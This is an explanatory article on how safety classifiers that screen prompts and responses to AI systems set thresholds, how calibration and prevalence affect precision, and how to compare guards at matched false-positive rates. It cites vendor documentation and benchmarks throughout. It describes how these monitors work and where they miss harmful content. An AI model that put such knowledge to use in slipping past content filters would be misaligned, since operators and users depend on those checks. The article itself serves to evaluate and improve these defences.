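# Thresholds and Calibration in Comparing and Deploying Safety Classifiers

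## How a safety classifier turns text into a decision to flag

A safety classifier, or guard, is a model that classifies text going into or coming out of an AI system as harmful or harmless. Most guards produce a score that is higher when harm is more likely. A rule then flags text that scores at or above a threshold and lets the rest pass. The operator decides what a flag does, which may be to block a request, cut off an answer, or send a conversation to a human reviewer.

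An operator can change the threshold without retraining the model that produces the score. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a single classifier for Bangla prompts with two thresholds, 0.43 for the paper's experiments and 0.35 for deployments meant to catch more harm. A prompt that scores 0.40 is refused only under the lower threshold. Guards also come with a default threshold, or a built-in rule that acts as one, for users who don't set their own. So when one guard catches more harm than another, the cause may be a better model or just a lower threshold.

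### Guards on prompts and on responses

A prompt guard reads the user's request before the AI system answers it. A response guard reads the answer, usually together with the request. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced Meta's guard of the same name. They treated checking requests and checking answers as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly supply it, and they believed they were the first to do so.

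There is a practical case for checking both the prompt and the response. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. No check on the question can catch that. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared classifiers given the prompt alone with classifiers given the prompt and the full response, and almost all of the best classifier's gain came from the response.

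A guard that is shown the response can still base its score mostly on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues built pairs in which the same prompt had one safe and one unsafe answer, and an early version of their guard handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Nearly every harmful answer in its training data was harmful from the first word, so the prompt was enough to predict the label. Good results on classifying prompts are therefore weak evidence that a guard classifies responses well, and a threshold that suits one task may not suit the other.

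### Scores, label probabilities and written verdicts

An operator's freedom to set the threshold depends on what the guard outputs. The most convenient output is a score that the developers trained the model to produce. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that, instead of text, returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. By default, it flags an item when the highest score is at least 0.5. Inan and colleagues also used the highest category score to reduce the output of hosted moderation services to one number.

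OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a service that returns 13 category scores, a yes-or-no flag for each category and an overall flag. In the guide's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block.

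Some guards score a response while the AI system is still writing it, and then one threshold may not be enough. HaloGuard 2.0 gives a probability of harm at every token (a word or piece of a word). A single threshold would flag isolated spikes, and a rule that required a long run of high scores could never flag a short harmful answer. Lenin and colleagues chose to stop the response if one token scores 0.975 or above, or if two in a row score 0.70 or above.

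A second form of output needs a small calculation. Llama Guard is a language model whose first written token is either "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the probability it assigned to "unsafe" before writing anything. Language models give each candidate token a raw number called a logit. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, state the conversion for any set of label tokens, which for two labels is:

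p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe))

Here z is the logit of each label. Logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe" give a score of 0.73. If the operator just lets the model output the more likely label, the threshold is implicitly 0.5.

Methods for computing this score differ slightly. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a study of guards for Taiwanese users, uses the probability of the label the model wrote, or 1 minus that probability if the label was "safe". Suppose a model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3, "safe" 0.5 and all other tokens 0.2. The formula above gives a score of 0.375 and *TWGuard*'s method gives 0.5, which is enough to change the verdict at a threshold of 0.5. The two scores are nearly equal when the two labels have nearly all the probability, as they usually do in a guard trained to answer with them.

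Some guards write out a verdict and give no score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents models that read a developer's policy and a piece of content, then return a conclusion with their reasoning. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model, but a written verdict has no threshold to adjust. Ovalle and colleagues write that it gives a team "no direct way to trade false positives against detection."

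Graded labels give an operator some choice over what to flag. Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from Alibaba, sorts content into safe, controversial and unsafe, so the operator has two settings, counting controversial content as either safe or harmful. When Chu and colleagues counted it as harmful, the share of harmless prompts flagged tripled to 3.9%. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), some hosted services return grades such as low, medium and high, or whole numbers from 0 to 7. These scales give the operator a few more settings.

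A guard model that reasons before answering can still provide a score if its token probabilities are available. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) let the model finish reasoning, added the opening of the answer, and read off the probabilities of "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next token. The resulting score was not much use for fine adjustment. At a threshold of 0.5, their fine-tuned guard caught 76.9% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. When the threshold was raised until only 1% of harmless items were flagged, it caught 13.8% of harmful items, while the same classifier without reasoning caught 40.0%. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1 even when the classification was wrong, so a strict threshold could no longer separate mistaken flags from correct ones. Asking the model to state its confidence in words worked even less well, and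 on several datasets the stated confidence caught no harmful items at the 1% limit.

### A million requests a day

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day and 0.1% of them are harmful, a share called the prevalence. The day's traffic then includes 1,000 harmful requests and 999,000 harmless ones. The operator is choosing between two settings.

Setting A flags 90% of the harmful requests (its detection rate, often called recall or true-positive rate in papers) and 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). These two rates are its operating point. Setting B, which could be the same guard with a higher threshold, has a detection rate of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

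| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 900 | 700 |
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 300 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 41% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Under setting A, a reviewer will find nothing wrong with about eleven of every twelve flagged requests, even though the guard wrongly flags only 1% of harmless requests. This is because harmless requests are so common that 1% of them is ten times the number of harmful requests.

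Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, give the general formula. Write π for the prevalence, d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds that any request is harmful, multiplied by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate. That ratio is 90 for setting A and 700 for setting B. Starting from odds of 1 to 999, A reaches about 0.09 to 1 and B about 0.7 to 1. B has higher precision because its tenfold lower false-positive rate far outweighs its lower detection rate.

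Many papers sum up a guard in one number, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate: twice their product divided by their sum. Because precision depends on prevalence, F1 does too, and the two settings can change places without any change in the guard:

| Prevalence | Precision, A | Precision, B | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced benchmark) | 99% | 99.9% | 0.94 | 0.82 |
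| 20% | 96% | 99% | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 1% | 48% | 88% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.1% (the daily traffic) | 8.3% | 41% | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The two settings tie at a prevalence of about 3%. Above that A has the higher F1, and below it B does. A team that picked A for its score on a balanced benchmark would be picking the setting with less than a third of B's F1 on its own traffic. (This does not prove that B is the right choice. B misses 200 more harmful requests a day, and F1 contains no information about what a miss or a false alarm costs.)

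Working systems can achieve a false-positive rate near setting B's. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models, using thresholds that refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Prevalence is harder to estimate because it depends on what counts as harmful and on who the users are. Chu and colleagues started from 21,012 distinct prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese chatbot. An automatic filter selected 930 for annotators to read, and 48 of those were unsafe. That is 0.23% of the total, which is a minimum because nobody read the rest. Single categories can be much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes mental health conversations that raise safety concerns as "extremely rare", and heise's *ChatGPT*, a news report on the same work, gives OpenAI's estimate that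 0.01% of messages show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania.

Harmful samples are usually much more common in test sets than in deployment. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents, and in the test sets that mixed both classes, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. Chu and colleagues set the harmful share of their own test set at 20%, where Llama Guard 3 had a detection rate of 56.4%, a false-positive rate of 2.6% and a precision of 84%. If the same detection and false-positive rates held at a prevalence of 0.1%, precision would be about 2%.

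A detector's precision on one dataset can be very different from its precision on another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports on a detector from another field that averaged 95.5% precision on two pools of data in which 82% and 100% of items were positive. On a third pool, where 10.5% of items were positive, its precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7% from that pool's prevalence and detection rate.

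The formula still needs the right false-positive rate, which also varies with the data. Abbasi and colleagues tested one detector at a fixed prevalence of 2% and found a precision of 7.6%, but changing only the proportion of difficult harmless cases gave precisions from 3.9% to 11.7%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends estimating the false-positive rate on the deployment's own benign traffic and reporting precision over a range of plausible prevalences rather than at a single guessed value.

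### Ranking, calibration and operating point

People often call a guard "good" or "well calibrated" without saying which of three properties they mean. Ranking is how well the scores place harmful items above harmless ones, whatever the threshold. Calibration is how well the scores match actual probabilities, so that about 30% of items scoring 0.3 are harmful. The operating point, as above, is the pair of rates that a particular threshold produces on particular data. Some papers also use "calibrate" to mean setting a threshold, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* does when it describes classifiers "calibrated" to a refusal rate.

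Three hypothetical guards show how much these can differ. Each scores the same eight items, and each item can represent a thousand similar items.

| Guard | Scores of harmless items | Scores of harmful items | Flags at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 | none |
| Y | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | all eight |
| Z | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.04, 0.05, 0.90, 0.95 | two harmful, no harmless |

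Guard X ranks items perfectly, since every harmful item scores above every harmless one. But it is poorly calibrated, because about three in ten items scoring around 0.3 should be harmful, but all of them are. Its operating point at a threshold of 0.5 is useless. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch every harmful item with no false alarms, but it would not change the calibration.

Guard Y is perfectly calibrated because it gives every item a 50% chance of being harmful, and half of them are. But its scores can't separate the harmful items from the harmless ones, so any threshold flags either all the items or none.

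Guard Z is poorly calibrated, and its AUROC (the chance that a random harmful item outscores a random harmless one) is 0.5, no better than random guessing. But at a threshold of 0.5, it catches half of the harmful items with no false alarms, so an operator who cannot tolerate false alarms might be happy with it. Catching the other half would require a threshold so low that it flags everything.

An operator can move the operating point by changing the threshold. Rescaling the scores without changing their order can repair calibration. Fixing bad ranking usually requires a different model.

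Real guards show the same splits. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 guards at a threshold of 0.5. On SafeRLHF, a set of responses with safety labels, Google's ShieldGemma 2B had an AUPRC (a summary of precision across all thresholds) of 0.91 but an F1 of only 0.26. That looks like guard X, which orders responses well, and most harmful responses probably score below the threshold. The largest Qwen3Guard had the best average AUPRC, 0.94, but its average F1 of 0.83 was below the 0.85 of LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model. LLaDA-Guard also had the lower calibration error, 0.09 against 0.14. Which of the two ranks higher depends on the metric and, for F1, also on the choice of threshold.

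## Finding the threshold each guard actually uses

A guard's detection rate and F1 score depend on its decision rule, so readers of a published comparison need to know that rule. Some papers state it, and in others it follows from the way the guard writes its answer. With hosted services, the vendor may keep the rule secret or may have changed it since the test.

### Rules built into the guard

*HarmAug-Guard*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for a small classifier of that name, gives the threshold explicitly. The software flags an item when the probability of "unsafe" is at least 0.5, the value used in the paper that introduced the classifier, and the benchmark table lists the rule behind each result. The same threshold can still produce very different false-positive rates on different datasets. The guard wrongly flagged 3.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 28.8% of those in OR-Bench, although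 both datasets test for refusal of harmless requests.

Guards that write either "safe" or "unsafe" have a threshold of 0.5 even if nobody mentions it. How strict that is depends partly on the training data. Chu and colleagues made their guard, TWGuard, by training Llama Guard 3 8B further on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts, 7% of them harmful. They also trained two versions on smaller sets in which about half the prompts were harmful, and tested all three on the same 133 harmful and 532 harmless prompts:

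| Training set | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 16,267 prompts, 7% harmful | 125 | 1 |
| 2,336 prompts, half harmful | 128 | 5 |
| 1,078 prompts, half harmful, none of them machine-written | 130 | 9 |

Correct flags and false alarms rise together down the table, much as they would if a single guard's threshold were lowered. The counts are small and the training sets also differ in size, so the share of harmful examples may not fully explain this pattern. Still, two guards that both use a threshold of 0.5 are not necessarily equally strict.

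With three labels, choosing the most likely one is no longer equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5. Suppose Qwen3Guard gives "safe" a probability of 0.40, "controversial" 0.35 and "unsafe" 0.25. It writes "safe" and the item passes, even though the other two labels total 0.60. If the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" were swapped, it would write "unsafe" at a probability of only 0.40.

Researchers who test Qwen3Guard also have to report whether they counted the middle label as harmful (the strict reading) or as safe (the loose one). In the test by Chu and colleagues, the strict reading gave the better F1, but 18 of its 21 false alarms were about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. For a Taiwanese service, then, choosing between strict and loose is largely a decision about how to treat political conversation.

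Test labels may include a middle grade too. *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a benchmark in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, has a "sensitive" label for content that might upset some people without being clearly harmful. Its scoring counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. Roughly half the prompts about local taboos are labeled sensitive, so counting them as harmful instead could greatly change the same guard's measured error rates.

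Guards that score several categories need a rule for combining the scores. Most compare the highest score with one threshold, as Iris Content Guard does, and false alarms then add up across categories. If each of 14 categories wrongly flagged a different 0.1% of harmless items, the guard would wrongly flag 1.4% of them.

Averaging the category scores can give a different verdict from taking their maximum. *Azure Content Safety*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for software that calls Microsoft's moderation service, describes both methods. The software uses the maximum by default, with a threshold of 2 on a scale from 0 to 7. A text with a severity of 6 for violence and 0 for the other three categories is unsafe by the maximum but passes by the average, which is 1.5.

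### Recovering a score from the label tokens

An evaluator who can run the model can often get a score from a guard that normally returns only a label. Chu and colleagues did this for Llama Guard 3 and TWGuard, whose first token is the verdict:

1. Give the guard the item in its usual template, and request the log-probability of the first token it writes.
2. Raise e to that number to get the token's probability. A log-probability of −0.105 gives 0.90.
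3. If the token is "unsafe", use this probability as the score. If it is "safe", subtract the probability from 1, so that 0.90 becomes 0.10.
4. Repeat this for every labelled item, then count how many harmful and harmless items score at or above each possible threshold.

Some guards write other text before the verdict, and the evaluator then needs the probability at the position where the label appears. If the software rounds log-probabilities to two decimal places, every "safe" verdict with a probability above about 99.5% gets a score of exactly 0, and no threshold can separate those items. Requesting the log-probability of "unsafe" directly avoids this.

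Recovered scores can help show whether a new guard is better or just has a different threshold. TWGuard caught 94.0% of the harmful prompts where Llama Guard 3 had caught 56.4%, and its false-positive rate fell from 2.6% to 0.2%. The verdicts are enough to show that a different threshold can't explain this result by itself, because lowering a threshold never reduces false alarms. The three versions of TWGuard are harder to compare because the versions that caught more harm also raised more false alarms. Their recovered scores gave an AUPRC of 0.970 for the main version and about 0.95 for the other two, so the main version seems to rank prompts slightly better as well as flag them more strictly.

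An evaluator who has only verdicts knows one operating point for each guard. If guard A catches more harm than guard B but also flags more harmless items, the evaluator can't tell whether B would match A at a lower threshold. Nor can the evaluator tell how far below the threshold a missed prompt scored. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 harmful prompts. If most of those scored around 0.4, a lower threshold would catch them, but if most scored 0.001, the operator needs a different guard.

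In guards that reason from a written policy, the policy's wording partly replaces a threshold. Chu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard the policy from Llama Guard's template to make the comparison fair, and the model had the highest false-positive rate in their test, 7.0%. An operator who wanted fewer false alarms could rewrite the policy, but would have to rerun the test to see the effect.

### How far 0.5 can be from the best threshold

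*SEA-SafeguardBench* tested three guards over a range of thresholds, on both prompts and responses. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 peaked at a threshold of around 0.1 and fell at higher thresholds. The paper concludes that the usual threshold of 0.5 is often a poor choice and may greatly understate how well a guard can perform.

Some of this would happen even with calibrated scores. F1 equals twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of harmful items. Flagging one more item with probability p of being harmful adds, on average, 2p to the top of that fraction and 1 to the bottom, which raises F1 whenever p is more than half the current F1. So a calibrated guard whose best F1 is 0.8 reaches it at a threshold of 0.4, and no calibrated guard needs a threshold above 0.5 to reach its best F1. A calibrated guard would peak at 0.1 only if its best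 F1 were as low as 0.2. More likely, these two guards give low scores to a lot of harmful content.

The third guard, Gemma-3 27B, was a general-purpose model that was given instructions for the task but not specially trained for it. It tended to flag too much, and raising the threshold did little to correct this. Its results barely changed across the thresholds tested, which implies that few of its scores lay between them. Comparing the guards at 0.5 therefore puts the two trained ones at a disadvantage but hardly affects Gemma.

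These results don't show that 0.1 is a good default. In the benchmark's general section, 349 of every 600 prompts are harmful, so F1 favors a guard that flags freely. On traffic where harm is rare, false alarms would far outnumber correct flags at 0.1, and F1 would peak at a higher threshold. The sweep also chose the best threshold on the same data it used to measure F1, so the peak F1 is a little higher than it would be on new data.

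### The defaults of four hosted services

The large hosted services from OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS (*Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*) and Google (*Safety settings*) have four quite different arrangements, according to their documentation. Microsoft has two rows in the table because developers can call its classifier directly or use the filters that come with its hosted models.

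| Service | Output | Default rule | Strictest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | a flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category | unpublished cutoffs | the developer's own rule |
| Azure AI Content Safety, called directly | a severity from 0 to 7 for each category | none, the caller chooses | the lowest severity |
| Azure filters on hosted models | a severity grade for each category | flag medium and above | "Low" |
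| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | a confidence grade for each category, and an action | none stated in AWS's guide | "High" |
| Gemini API | an error if a filter blocks the content | off, for Gemini 2.5 and later | "Block most" |

OpenAI does not publish the cutoffs behind its flags or a way to look them up. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), an information sheet from June, gives an AUPRC for each category but no thresholds. The cutoffs are evidently not all 0.5, since a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* describes an image that the service flagged for violence at a score of 0.35. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a score of 0.38 for graphic violence did not trigger a flag. If both results came from the same version of the model, the two categories have different cutoffs. An evaluator can narrow down each cutoff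 by scoring many items and noting the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged score.

Developers can ignore the flags and apply their own thresholds to the scores. But OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, so it warns that such rules "may need recalibration over time", meaning that developers may have to set their thresholds again.

Microsoft's scale measures severity, defined by the consequences of showing the content, so a low grade can mean that the classifier is quite sure it has found something mild. The default filters on hosted models deliberately allow low-severity content in both prompts and responses. A benchmark that labels mild insults as harmful will therefore count every one as a miss, even though the filter is working as configured.

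The names of the settings are also easy to misread. On Azure, "High" is the most permissive active setting because it flags only high-severity content. On Bedrock, "High" is the strictest setting because it refers to the strength of the filter, which blocks content at low, medium or high confidence. Microsoft mistakenly calls "Low" the least restrictive setting in one guide, directly after explaining that it flags content at low severity and higher.

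Bedrock users choose a filter strength for each category and, according to AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, can choose different strengths for prompts and responses. The nearest thing to a default is in documentation from another company, Turbot, for its tool that manages cloud settings. *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings* lists the AWS console's "Default settings" as medium for the five categories of harmful content and high for prompt attacks. In a paper that used Bedrock, "with default settings" probably refers to these strengths, but it would be better to list them.

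Gemini's default filter setting depends on the date and the model. An earlier version of Google's documentation listed the default for all categories as "Block some", which blocks content with a medium or high probability of harm. A later version listed "Block none" for newer stable models and "Block some" for most others. The adjustable filters are now off by default, and Google gives the models' own safety as the reason. Certain protections, such as those for children, always stay on. So a test of a recent Gemini model with default settings measures only the model's own refusals and these fixed protections.

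For the business version of the service, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* gives the default as off from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, but a list of values further down the same page marks "block medium and above" as the default. The blocking rule also depends on where the developer sets it. The API's standard method blocks content if either its probability of harm or its severity reaches the chosen level, while the web console uses probability alone. In one of the page's examples, a response is rated negligible for probability of hate speech but low for severity. If only the hate speech filter were active, at its strictest setting, the API's standard method would block that response and the console would allow it.

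Google Cloud's "off" setting returns no ratings. Its "block none" setting returns scores without blocking anything, but Google does not offer it to every user.

### One classifier, several defaults

Many operators get a classifier through someone else's software, which may come with its own threshold. For example, two tools apply different thresholds to scores from Perspective, a Google service that rates the toxicity of comments from 0 to 1. Coral makes comment software for news sites, and its *Toxic Comments* sets the default threshold at 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to edit it, and if it still scores too high, it goes to a moderator. OpenDCAI's *PerspectiveFilter* (2025), a tool for cleaning datasets, discards any text that scores above 0.5.

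A comment with a score of 0.6 would therefore appear on the news site without a warning but be excluded from the dataset. Both defaults may be reasonable, since discarding some harmless text usually does little harm to a dataset, while readers resent undeserved warnings. But "toxic according to Perspective" is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold.

Tools that use Azure AI Content Safety also set different default thresholds, but some of the differences don't change what gets flagged. MuleSoft, whose software connects business systems, rejects content at a severity of 2 or more. LangWatch, which makes tools for monitoring language models, uses a threshold of 1 and the short version of Azure's severity scale, both by default. The short scale has only the values 0, 2, 4 and 6, so thresholds of 1 and 2 flag the same items on it.

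Both companies are stricter than Microsoft is with its own hosted models. Two of Microsoft's guides share several example sentences, labeled with a severity number in one and a grade in the other. In these examples, severities 2 and 3 match "low" and 5 matches "medium". The short scale combines 4 and 5 into one level, so Microsoft's default of medium seems to correspond to a threshold of 4.

Wording matters on a scale this coarse. WSO2, another software company, says its filter blocks content that exceeds the threshold, while MuleSoft's blocks content at or above it. Taken literally, a setting of 2 on the short scale would block severity 2 in MuleSoft's product, but WSO2's would block only severity 4 and above.

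### Why some benchmarks use only verdicts

Large comparisons must handle all these kinds of output at once, and some use verdicts instead of scores. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on material from eight fields, including finance, law and social media, and used each guard's verdicts to report F1, detection rate and false-positive rate. They said they left out AUPRC because hosted services such as Azure's and Amazon's don't reveal explicit scores, and because nobody has clearly shown that the token probabilities of guards like Llama Guard are calibrated.

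The second reason is weak, because AUPRC depends on the order of the scores, not on their calibration. The first is a real but partial obstacle. Azure returns severities, and AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* reference page lists four grades of confidence in Bedrock's output. *SEA-SafeguardBench* converted grades like these to numbers, spacing Azure's eight levels evenly between 0 and 1 and assigning LakeraGuard's five labels the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The exact values don't affect AUPRC as long as the order is right. But a guard with five grades has few operating points, so it may have none near the false-positive rate at which an evaluator wants to compare guards.

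Relying on verdicts makes some of Kang and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They found that guards tend to miss harm rather than raise false alarms, which they call a conservative bias. This bias may reflect the guards' default thresholds as much as their ability to recognise harm. Kang and colleagues tested a permissive and a defensive version of NVIDIA's Aegis guard, and on social media messages the permissive version caught 48.6% of harmful items and the defensive version 70.6%.

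Azure's filter caught only 12.7% of harmful items on the same messages, and a lower severity threshold might have caught more. The filter caught none of the harmful items in finance. A different threshold would probably not have helped there, because the service's categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and the harmful items were about things like fraud and insider trading.

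## Comparing guards at the same false-positive rate

Many comparisons rank guards by F1 without matching their false-positive rates. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, which Artificial Analysis wrote in partnership with NVIDIA, tests guards from NVIDIA and others on 7,232 prompts, converts each answer to safe or unsafe, and leads with F1 averaged over three datasets. The article also shows how much safe content each guard allows, and recommends a permissive guard for consumer chat and a restrictive one for high-stakes uses. But an operator can make a permissive guard more restrictive by lowering its threshold, if it has one. Comparing how much harmful content the guards catch at the same false-positive rate is more useful.

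### The procedure

1. Choose a limit on the false-positive rate before looking at any results. Ideally it comes from the deployment, for example from the number of flags that reviewers can read in a day.
2. Score a set of harmless items with each guard, and find each guard's lowest threshold that flags no more than the permitted share.
3. Apply those thresholds, unchanged, to separate harmful and harmless items.
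4. Report each guard's detection rate and false-positive rate on the separate items, with intervals, and an interval for the difference in detection.

In step 2, tied scores can keep the number of false alarms below the limit. Suppose the limit is 1% of 1,000 harmless items, which allows ten false alarms. Seven items score above 0.99 and eight score exactly 0.99. A threshold of 0.99 would flag all 15, so the threshold must be just above 0.99, which flags seven. The evaluator can't count three of the eight tied items to reach the limit, because no threshold could separate them from the other five in use.

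Ties like these occur. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, set a classifier's threshold just above the fourth-highest of 192 harmless scores, which allowed up to three false alarms. It produced none, so the four highest scores must have been identical. Xiao's results also show why step 4 includes the false-positive rate on separate items. On harmless replies built from new templates, thresholds set this way flagged 15 of 192 from one AI model and 69 of 192 from another.

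To compute the interval in step 4, the evaluator can resample the items many times, keeping those from the same conversation together, and recompute both guards' detection rates each time. Using the same resampled items for both guards cancels out the variation from items that are hard for every guard.

A guard that gives only verdicts has a single false-positive rate, so the evaluator has to adjust the other guard's threshold to match it. *BioFirewall* (2026) does this for a gate that scores genetic sequences for biosecurity risk. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 28.1% of the hazardous items while flagging 1.5% of the harmless ones, and at that same false-positive rate the gate caught 92.1%. Claude Sonnet 5, under one way of reading its answers, caught 83.2% of hazardous items while flagging 37.6% of harmless ones, and the gate caught 99.8% at that rate. The second result is weak evidence for the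 gate, since almost any decent ranking catches most hazardous items when it is allowed to flag a third of the harmless ones. Comparisons at low rates are more informative but less stable, because with 362 harmless items, the threshold for a 1% rate depends on only about four of them.

### A ranking that reverses twice

Ovalle and colleagues' evaluation, published with Iris Content Guard in November 2026, shows how much matching false-positive rates can change a ranking. Its request set has 1,479 harmful and 1,716 harmless requests. The models compared with Iris included DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose reasoning model, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, the smaller of OpenAI's two guards that read a written policy. Both received Iris's policy in the prompt.

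| | F1 at default | Harmless flagged at default | Harmful caught at default | Harmful caught at 5% limit | Harmful caught at 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 87.3% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 4.8% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 90.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |

The default detection rates come from rearranging the formula for F1. For a guard that catches T of H harmful items and raises F false alarms:

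T = F1 × (F + H) / (2 − F1)

DeepSeek raised 148 false alarms, so T is 0.885 × 1,627 / 1.115, or about 1,291 requests.

At default settings, DeepSeek leads GPT-OSS-Safeguard by 12 points of F1, but it also flags nearly twice as many harmless requests. When both thresholds are set to give a 5% false-positive rate, GPT-OSS-Safeguard catches 66.1% of harmful requests and DeepSeek only 46.6%. At 10%, DeepSeek leads again, with 87.3% to 74.9%. These gaps are too large to be sampling error. With 1,479 harmful requests, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 points either side of each detection rate, or somewhat more if a guard tends to catch or miss related requests together.

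The limit is therefore a variable in the comparison, just as the threshold was. An evaluator who reports detection at a single limit may be choosing the winner without realising it. The same thing happens with responses. Shieldstral-1.0-3B, a small guard from Mistral AI, beats the general-purpose model GLM-5.3-Flash by 65.7% to 48.3% at the 5% limit and loses by 76.3% to 87.0% at 10%. If the deployment doesn't dictate a limit, it is safer to report several. (Ovalle and colleagues also give a partial AUROC, which summarises the whole range from 0 to 10%.)

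Iris's own lead warrants more caution, because its developer, Reflection, wrote both the benchmark and the policy that defines harm in it. Iris was trained on that policy, while most rivals received it in a prompt and Qwen3Guard used its own policy. On ten public benchmark sets with their original labels, Shieldstral had a higher average F1 than Iris on both requests (0.819 against 0.816) and responses (0.853 against 0.820). Iris overtook it after Ovalle and colleagues removed the 16% of items whose labels two AI judges flagged as inconsistent with the policy.

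This doubt applies less to the reversal between DeepSeek and GPT-OSS-Safeguard, since neither is Reflection's model. But the reversal does depend on the benchmark's mix of items, which deliberately includes harmless requests from gray areas. A threshold that flags 5% of the benchmark's harmless items would probably flag a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

### Why a stricter limit costs some guards so much

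A 5% false-positive limit allows 85 false alarms on the harmless requests. Bringing DeepSeek within the limit removed at least 63 of its 148 false alarms, along with about 600 correct flags. Bringing Iris within it removed at least 114 false alarms but only about 180 correct flags.

Ovalle and colleagues attribute the difference to verdict probabilities that cluster near 0 and 1, the same problem Chegini and colleagues found in guards that reason. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning guard for text and images were 0 or 1. With its false-positive rate limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

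GPT-OSS-Safeguard is also a reasoning model, but its default false-positive rate on requests was 4.8%, already within the 5% limit, so its threshold barely changed. On responses, its default rate was 10.1%, and the share of harmful items it caught fell from about 68% by default to 35.4% at the 5% limit, a large drop similar to DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's poor result on requests therefore does not show that GPT-OSS-Safeguard has better scores in general, because the 5% limit happened to fall between the two models' default rates on requests.

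This also makes sense of an exception that Chegini and colleagues found in a related task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. Reasoning usually lowered detection at a 1% false-positive limit, but on one dataset it raised detection from 26.6% to 70.6%. The reasoning model's default false-positive rate on that dataset was only 2.4%, so there were few false alarms to remove to meet the limit.

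Unusable answers can also count toward the false-positive limit. Ovalle and colleagues treat an unusable answer to a harmless item as a false positive, and changing the threshold can't remove it.

### Are token probabilities unfair to reasoning guards?

Ovalle and colleagues took each prompted model's score from the first token of its verdict, which a reasoning model writes after it has finished reasoning. A defender of these models could object that this token is the wrong place to measure their uncertainty. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), a study of AI judges, argues that when a judge writes its reasons first, it has already committed itself there, and the verdict token only copies that commitment. A probability of 0.9999 may then mean only that the verdict agrees with the reasoning before it. In an example from Chegini and colleagues, a harmless prompt had a 9% probability of "unsafe" before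 the reasoning and 99% by the end, so the final score showed none of the early doubt.

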